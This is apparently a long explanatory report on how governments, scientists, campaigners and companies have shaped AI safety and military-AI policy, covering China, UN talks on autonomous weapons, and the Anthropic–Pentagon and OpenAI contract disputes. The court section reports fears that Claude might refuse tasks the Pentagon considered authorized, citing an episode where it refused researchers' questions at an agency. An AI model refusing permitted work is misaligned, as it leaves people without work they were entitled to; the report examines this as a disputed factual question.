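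DeepSeek itself was more flexible in South Korea. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads there on the advice of the data protection authority. It admitted it hadn't taken enough account of Korean law, changed its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores in April. The dispute was about personal data rather than dangerous capabilities. The regulator had leverage because it could keep DeepSeek out of the Korean market, and it asked for specific changes the company could make.

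Scientists' criticism has sometimes led to substantive debate. Bengio has warned that openly releasing powerful models, as many Chinese developers do, could be catastrophic. In a February 2025 article, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister closely connected to CnAISDA, conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness also makes their faults easier to find.

### What Chinese developers have published

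Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul AI safety commitments in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in February 2025. Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, none of them Chinese.

A Chinese version of the promises attracted far more companies. Seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments released by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. Singer and colleagues treat this as a foreign idea that spread because Chinese institutions adapted it. Companies had an obvious reason to prefer the domestic version, since the ministry matters much more to their business than the British or South Korean government does. But signing doesn't show that any of the seventeen now tests its models differently.

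Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required providers of generative AI to carry out safety evaluations that focus on preventing politically sensitive content. A model could pass these evaluations and still give useful help to someone making a chemical weapon.

Research institutes have done more on the dangers that foreign critics worry about. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. The framework uses "red lines" for intolerable risks, as the IDAIS scientists did. Concordia also has close ties to researchers abroad, and one of its staff helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. Foreign influence on this work is therefore plausible, though no regulator seems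 to have required the tests.

DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model after outsiders asked for more information. It had released the R1 paper in January 2025 and later submitted it to the journal *Nature*. The reviewers asked for clarification on several points, and the version that *Nature* published in September covered the model's safety in more detail and included test results. The reviewers had some leverage because they could advise against publication. They also asked in private, and the information was easy to provide.

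### Safety or diplomacy?

Sceptics can explain much of China's safety language as diplomacy at the expense of the United States. Xi promoted the new AI organization to Asia-Pacific leaders in autumn 2025 after Trump skipped their summit, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, describes how Beijing uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" to argue for its own vision of global governance. In Shanghai, Xi put the demand for human control and the complaint about national security in the same paragraph, so governments that welcomed the demand also had to listen to the complaint. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts are sincere but suspect that the government supports CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions.

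This reading fits the offers to developing countries well, but it doesn't explain when the safety language began. Chinese officials were asking for human control in 2021 and for a stop button in 2023. The Biden administration was also promoting AI safety in 2023, so China could not yet present itself as the responsible alternative to a careless Washington. The reading also doesn't fit the Politburo session and the commitments from Chinese companies well, because they were mostly aimed at people in China.

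Beijing could be worried about AI and also enjoy embarrassing Washington. It would show its sincerity better by making sacrifices for safety, such as requiring its leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities and withhold models that fail. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues had found no such requirement, and Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth.

### Advice and accusation

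Advice seems to have worked better on China than accusation. Foreign scientists can point to an institute, company promises and some shared vocabulary as signs of influence, while public restrictions have mostly led to protests and threats of retaliation.

But the advisers asked for much less. An institute without its own staff costs almost nothing, and nobody knows how Beijing would have answered if the same scientists had privately asked it to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. The Korean case also suggests that a public complaint can succeed when it is specific and the critic controls a market, though that complaint targeted a company, not the Chinese government.

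The available evidence probably makes advice look more effective than it is. Organizers of the Beijing dialogue had reason to mention that officials liked their proposal, and Singer and colleagues' interviewees may have wanted credit for CnAISDA. Chinese ministries publish their replies to foreign accusations, so failed accusations are easy to count, but usually nobody announces it when officials listen politely to a scientist and then do nothing.

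## Has outside pressure changed state positions on military AI?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have asked for much more than the foreign scientists who influenced Chinese officials did. For more than a decade, they have sought a treaty that would limit what the world's strongest armies can build and use. Many more governments support a treaty now than in 2021, and some opponents have accepted wording they used to block. But there is no good evidence that any major military power has given up a weapon or changed its doctrine because of the campaign.

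An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person activates it. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose operator approves each strike is not autonomous in this sense, even if AI suggested the target.

### Who wants a treaty

The best-known critic is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called for new international law, and Guterres asked governments "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of more than 300 organizations. Austria has led the effort among governments at the UN General Assembly.

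Most of these critics want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can properly predict or control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that the law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, which is difficult if nobody knows what the weapon will attack. Opponents of this argument can answer that a more accurate and predictable weapon would solve the problem. The critics' moral argument doesn't depend on accuracy. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology", according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

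The critics have almost no leverage over the United States, Russia and China, the countries that matter most. No critic can withhold anything these countries need, so the critics have to rely on argument and on the number of governments that agree with them.

### Four years of votes

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a resolution about autonomous weapons each autumn. The full Assembly normally votes on it in December. The resolutions aren't binding.

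| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Talks in New York open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Finish drafting elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Normally votes in December | Negotiate an instrument |

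In all six votes from 2023 to 2025, between 90% and 93% of the countries voting were in favour, so the campaign hasn't gained many votes. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots still called the 2025 text "a modest approach" and was disappointed that it didn't call for negotiations to start urgently. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC described the resolution of October 2026 as a call by 163 states to negotiate. If so, the campaign kept almost the same level of support while asking for more.

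Three major military powers appear to have changed their positions, in different directions. India and Russia voted against the first resolution, while China and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In December 2024 India abstained, leaving only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed.

The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and against the one in 2025. The two it supported didn't commit it to negotiating a treaty. The 2023 resolution asked for a report, and the 2024 one provided for informal consultations open to all UN members, as Human Rights Watch (2024) noted. In 2023 the United States also said it opposed any parallel process that would undermine the expert talks in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

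The change of president is the most likely reason for the American vote in 2025, as it was for the reversal on civilian AI. In December 2025 the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Israel, which had abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023, also voted against the broader resolution. The United States did not attend when UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

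Governments sometimes vote against a principle they already accept. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although all three had already declared that humans would control nuclear launches, and the United States had agreed on the same principle with China in 2024. They may have objected because the resolution covered more than the decision to launch and was linked to the elimination of nuclear weapons. Counting such votes is therefore a poor way to judge what armies intend to do.

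### Three summits

A separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI began in The Hague in February 2023. The organizers asked governments to endorse general principles, such as keeping people responsible for the use of AI in war. These principles are far less demanding than a treaty on autonomous weapons would be.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
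| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | Yes |

About 85 countries attended the Spanish summit, so well over half of them declined to endorse its principles. China withdrew its support between the first summit and the second, and the United States between the second and the third.

The wording alone doesn't easily explain this, because none of the three texts was binding. The American change fits the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI. China had less reason to refuse in Seoul, where it would have been joining the United States, and two months later it accepted the narrower nuclear principle in a bilateral agreement. Beijing may prefer to negotiate with Washington directly, or in organizations where it has more influence, rather than sign a document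 that American allies drafted.

### A week in Geneva

The treaty negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. The convention hasn't produced a new law on weapons in 30 years, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report.

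A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument. The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, its chair told the committee preparing the next conference (UN Transcripts, 2026). The experts left the hardest question, whether the instrument would be binding, to the review conference in November.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines.

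The delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. It gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

The length of the mandate is closer to the ICRC's request than to Washington's. But a deadline for a text that may be voluntary matters much less than a deadline for a treaty. Guterres will leave office at the end of 2026 without the agreement he asked for.

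### How the main powers explained themselves

Russia mostly argued about procedure. It objected to the agenda on the first day and to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which forced delegates into informal sessions. Later it demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had not acted in good faith, whereas the Americans had looked for a compromise.

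The United States told the conference that Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at their meeting that week. It was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

China was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. This is less of a change than it seems, because China already supported new law in 2021, though only on the use of autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). A ban on use alone would let China keep building and storing the weapons.

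India has argued for years that a binding treaty would be premature and that the convention is the right place to discuss the subject. Israel was reluctant to accept binding rules going into the November conference, and it has long considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

According to the Guardian, Britain also opposed a new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement, as did France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. France may have been more flexible, since it also sought support for a mix of binding and voluntary provisions. Britain had voted for the General Assembly's first resolution and endorsed all three summit texts, so it seems willing to support principles as long as they don't become law.

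The opponents' strongest argument is that existing law is enough, and it is partly right. Nobody disputes that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and Hinds herself says that the commander remains responsible for making sure an attack is lawful. But this general duty doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a weapon before activating it, or how long he may let it search for targets. Two armies could answer these questions very differently and both claim to follow the law. A new agreement could settle them, although a voluntary one with precise rules might do more than a vague treaty.

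### More governments have joined the call

The campaign has had its clearest success in increasing state support for new international law on autonomous weapons. In December 2021 Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted such a law. By the start of 2024 it counted more than 100 that considered a treaty "necessary, urgent, and achievable" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The two counts may use slightly different criteria, but that is unlikely to explain such a big increase.

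A stricter measure is whether a government is ready to negotiate on a specific text. In September 2025, 42 states said they were. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number rose from over 40 to over 70 after a group of African states and others joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. By August, the supporters included 66 members of the convention, just over half of the 128 whose agreement is needed, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

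A group of African states joined in the same week, which looks like the result of deliberate diplomacy, although other governments could have persuaded them rather than campaigners. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan are another explanation. The UN says that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. Those drones weren't fully autonomous, but a government that has seen them kill civilians nearby probably doesn't need campaigners to persuade it that more autonomous drones matter.

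Joining also requires little sacrifice from countries that don't make such weapons, since a treaty would restrict their potential enemies more than it restricts them. The increase shows that the campaign can win over undecided governments, but it is weak evidence of whether the campaign can persuade a government that would have to give something up.

### Opponents have softened some of their wording

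The best test of whether outside pressure has changed state positions is to compare the last two review conferences. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations in 2021. Governments agreed only to consider "possible measures" over ten days in 2022. In 2026 the same countries accepted a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, along with a process for deciding whether it will be binding.

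Governments also accepted the experts' draft, which was the harder step. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons. Governments had been using the lack of a definition as a reason to hold back, as Türkiye did when it explained its position on the 2023 resolution. By September 2026, Türkiye's delegate was calling the agreed elements "a significant achievement" and "a solid basis" for further work (UN Transcripts).

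Türkiye made a small concession, probably a sincere one, but the experts may deserve more credit for it than the campaigners. The group met for three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and dealt with the objections one by one. Campaigners gave governments a reason to keep meeting, and Human Rights Watch welcomed the structure of the draft in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Still, the text could win unanimous support only because it left out the question that campaigners care about most.

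The United States hardly softened its position. In 2021 it proposed that governments spend two years considering a non-binding code of conduct, and in 2026 it proposed that they spend five years on non-binding guidelines.

The consensus rule also makes it difficult to tell whether a government is really open to a binding treaty. If Russia is certain to block one, other opponents can express interest in it without the risk of having to sign. China's support for a protocol would be much more convincing if it continued after Russia dropped its objection.

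Supporters could remove this cover by negotiating a treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch has suggested doing the same for autonomous weapons. The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, and even members can leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of Russia. But a treaty without the main powers would at least show which governments are willing to accept limits.

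### Doctrine and purchases

Nobody has produced a convincing case of an opponent changing its military practice because of the campaign. The closest is a US directive of November 2012, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch had published its first major report on the subject, calling for a ban, only two days earlier.

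The Pentagon was evidently already working on its directive, since no large ministry writes a weapons policy in two days. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it leaves open how much human judgment is appropriate. The Pentagon updated it in January 2023, before the General Assembly had held its first vote on autonomous weapons, and kept the phrase about human judgment. The directive shows that a military can have its own reasons for wanting control over its weapons, since commanders don't want them to attack the wrong target either.

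Known purchases point the other way. In early 2024 Human Rights Watch listed China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye among the countries investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons. All five had opposed the first resolution or abstained on it. According to the Guardian, the United States and Israel have used AI to help select targets for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. A person may have approved each strike, so the strikes don't show that either country has used autonomous weapons.

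Observers disagree about whether anyone has used autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots says that armies have already tested or used them, including in Ukraine, while KPBS reported in November 2026 that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely. The same drone can often operate with or without human control, depending on a software setting that nobody outside the unit can see.

The absence of evidence for concessions on military AI is less conclusive than it would be for landmines, which people can find in the ground. A government could have quietly required human approval for every strike because it feared criticism, and outsiders might never know. But it would have a good reason to announce the change, because the Red Cross and most of the UN would praise it. Governments' silence therefore counts somewhat against hidden concessions.

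### Would the public support a ban?

Campaigners use public opinion as a legal argument as well as a political one. Under the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the laws of war, "the public conscience" protects people where no specific treaty rule does. Campaigners argue that if most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, this counts against the weapons' legality.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm that opposition is with two survey experiments on Americans, published in 2016. People were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

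Governments make these arguments, so a defence ministry could probably reduce public opposition fairly easily. The experiments are old, though, and provide less evidence about how far legal or moral arguments could increase opposition. In the later experiments on climate policy, foreign criticism lowered Americans' approval most when their government had made only a small part of the cut it had promised. Critics of autonomous weapons can't cite a comparable promise, because the main military powers have been careful not to make one.

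## What do companies do when governments and critics disagree about military use?

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, so some of the most precise limits on military AI are in contracts between armies and their suppliers. Staff and campaigners may want a supplier to refuse military work, while a government may insist on every use the law allows. Google sided with its staff in 2018 but took on large military contracts again within a few years. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the US government went much further than ending the contract.

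### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. In spring 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google first responded that the software only flagged images for people to review. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

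A week later Pichai published AI principles. Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. This was a partial concession to the staff, who had asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology.

It is also one of the clearest cases of pressure changing a company's practice. The letter came before the decision, Greene named the backlash as a reason, and no law or accident explains the decision better. The employees had leverage because AI engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. The contract, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, was cheap to give up, though Google had hoped it would lead to bigger ones.

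On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, ending a pledge that had lasted six years and eight months. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Under its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, but a lawful weapon could meet both conditions.

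Competition is a better explanation for the change than pressure from Donald Trump's administration. He had taken office two weeks earlier, but there is no public evidence that his administration asked for it. Google had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, and American defence agencies were already using its rivals' models. Its staff had also lost much of their leverage. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Project Maven had continued without Google, with Palantir as a main contractor.

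### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in Europe. Microsoft had said in May that its reviews had found no evidence of the army using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it ordered another review after the report. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

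Smith said that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He thanked the Guardian for information the company could not have obtained itself, because it doesn't read its customers' data. Companies rarely credit their critics this openly, so his thanks are strong evidence that the report caused the decision.

Microsoft was much harsher with critics among its own employees. A group of current and former employees had been demanding that it end all its contracts with the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several people over their protests that summer. The protesters got Microsoft to switch off services to one military unit, but it kept its other Israeli military business, including cybersecurity.

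The journalists could damage Microsoft's reputation and had exposed it to legal risk under European privacy law, since the servers were in the EU. Microsoft and Unit 8200 had little leverage over each other. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Although Microsoft enforced its own rule, the surveillance probably continued elsewhere.

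### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin set out how those terms became the subject of a national dispute, and the two sides agree on most of the facts.

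In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the military's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, and in February 2026 it also loosened its own safety framework. But it kept two prohibitions, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

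On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. If Anthropic still refused by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats don't fit together well, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

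Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, issued orders to stop using its products. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

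More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what they might lose by doing business with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, was small by comparison, so the government's main leverage was its influence over Anthropic's other customers.

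Consumers moved the other way, making Claude the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), while an Instagram account calling for a boycott of ChatGPT gained about 10,000 followers. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that American users deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. The total on an ordinary day may have been low, so the increase doesn't show how many customers OpenAI lost.

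Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also filed briefs supporting it, as did retired military officers and technology trade associations, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The trade associations feared that the government could treat their own members the same way.

None of this changed either side's position on the two prohibitions, but the government retreated a little from its wider threats. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here". Government lawyers also told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary.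 Anthropic had leverage because the government still wanted its technology. In April officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

In California, Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The law he cited there concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. The government first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company can't reach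 a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority decided that the second law, from 2018, does not require hostile intent. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions. They ruled for the Pentagon because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might make the model refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge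 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The courts disagreed about the facts as well as the law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington judges relied partly on two episodes, one in which Claude refused researchers' questions at an agency and one in which Anthropic objected to a possible military operation. Lin had considered what appear to be the same episodes and given them little weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, and Amodei had then told the Pentagon he had no objection.

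The Pentagon's fear had some basis, since Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some requests, and no test can cover everything soldiers might ask. But the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, and an installed model doesn't change, so an officer is more likely to discover an unwanted refusal in a trial than in battle. The risk of such a refusal would justify buying a different model, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude in, say, its own accounts department.

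Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and contractors' work for it, while the government-wide ban and the wider boycott remain blocked. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is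 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to do so because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic had kept its two prohibitions through nine months of pressure, at the price of its Pentagon business.

### OpenAI signs, then amends

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement a few hours after Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two prohibitions and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had refused. OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because the models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would keep its own safety software in place, and staff with security clearances would be involved.

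Critics quickly found gaps in the contract. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out that the government had stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance. The contract also protected only "private information", which left out the location and browsing records that agencies can buy from data brokers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

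| Subject | Terms announced on February 28 | Terms announced on March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion in the published excerpts | Pentagon "affirmed" that they won't use the service without a new agreement |
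| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

Public pressure almost certainly caused these changes. They came within three days of the first announcement, and Altman admitted to staff that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon gave up little, since it already said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in doing it.

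Many critics were not satisfied. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) noted that words such as "intentionally" leave room for incidental collection, in which an agency gathers Americans' data while targeting foreigners. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract contained the promise about intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't neutral, but OpenAI could have answered him by publishing the full contract instead of only excerpts.

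The clause on autonomous weapons drew less attention and is weaker. It prohibits only what law or Pentagon policy already prohibits, and the Pentagon's directive doesn't ban such weapons. OpenAI responds that a model running only in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need the model on the device itself. That protection depends on where the model runs, which a later contract could change.

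In July OpenAI published principles for all its national security work. They require human judgment over the use of force, but this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People may instead decide in advance what type of target a system can attack, where and for how long. Many weapons that campaigners call autonomous would meet that description. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the February prohibitions still apply and are consistent with the principles. The two may be consistent, but only if "directing" an autonomous weapon has a fairly narrow meaning. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still reporting the February limits as company policy in late November.

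Oddly, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it had punished Anthropic for. OpenAI's wording defers to existing law almost everywhere, so the Pentagon may have seen accepting it as no concession. Officials may also have wanted to make an example of Anthropic for defying them in public, as Lin argued.

### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that voters choose a president, the president and Congress decide what the military may do, and a company that sells to the military shouldn't add rules of its own. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department didn't want mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic's prohibitions on these two uses were unnecessary, and the government objected to the company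 having a say.

Michael told the court that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it for permission whenever it needed an exception to a prohibition. No commander would want to depend on getting permission that way. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses.

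In its July principles, OpenAI points out that nobody elected it and says that accountable governments should make the hard decisions about force and privacy. This position is reasonable, but it also suits OpenAI's interests because the company has a Pentagon contract.

Anthropic's two prohibitions need separate defences. On weapons, Amodei was mostly claiming that his product wasn't fit for the use. A company can say that without trying to direct military operations, and the people who train a model may know more about its failures than the customer does. On surveillance, he was making a political judgment that the law had fallen behind the technology. Elected officials have a much better claim to settle that question, though a company doesn't have to sell its help in the meantime.

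Amodei also conceded that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument about democracy therefore supports ending the contract, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon could do that. It supports a boycott much less strongly, since a boycott would make it costly for any supplier to say no. Voters also had little direct say in the Pentagon's own rule. Hegseth required "any lawful use" in AI contracts through a departmental memorandum in January 2026, and Congress had not voted on it.

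Congress could pass laws limiting domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI says it would support such limits. The phrase "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited, and suppliers would have less reason to write their own terms.

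## When do AI companies give way to critics, and when do they fight back?

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it was a large customer with influence over other customers. Most critics of AI companies are campaigners, researchers, state officials or ordinary users, and have much less power. Companies have dropped a policy within days in response to some of them and spent heavily against others in elections. Management scholars have studied similar responses for decades, mostly in cases where activists called a boycott.

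### What companies do about boycotts

*Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) sets out a research agenda on conflicts that people try to settle without lawmakers or courts. An activist and a company compete for public support, consumers decide whether to join a boycott, and the two sides bargain over how to end it. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) attributes the activist's influence to the possibility that the public will support the cause. It also describes three reasons a company might make concessions, which are profit, altruism and threats. These are hard to tell apart from outside, since a company that fears a boycott may announce the same reform as one that sees a marketing opportunity.

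Boycotts rarely reduce a company's sales much. Many people who denounce a company keep buying from it out of habit, and others, like the animal rights activists who boycott KFC, were never customers. Management professor Brayden King says in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the best predictor of a boycott's success is how much media attention it gets.

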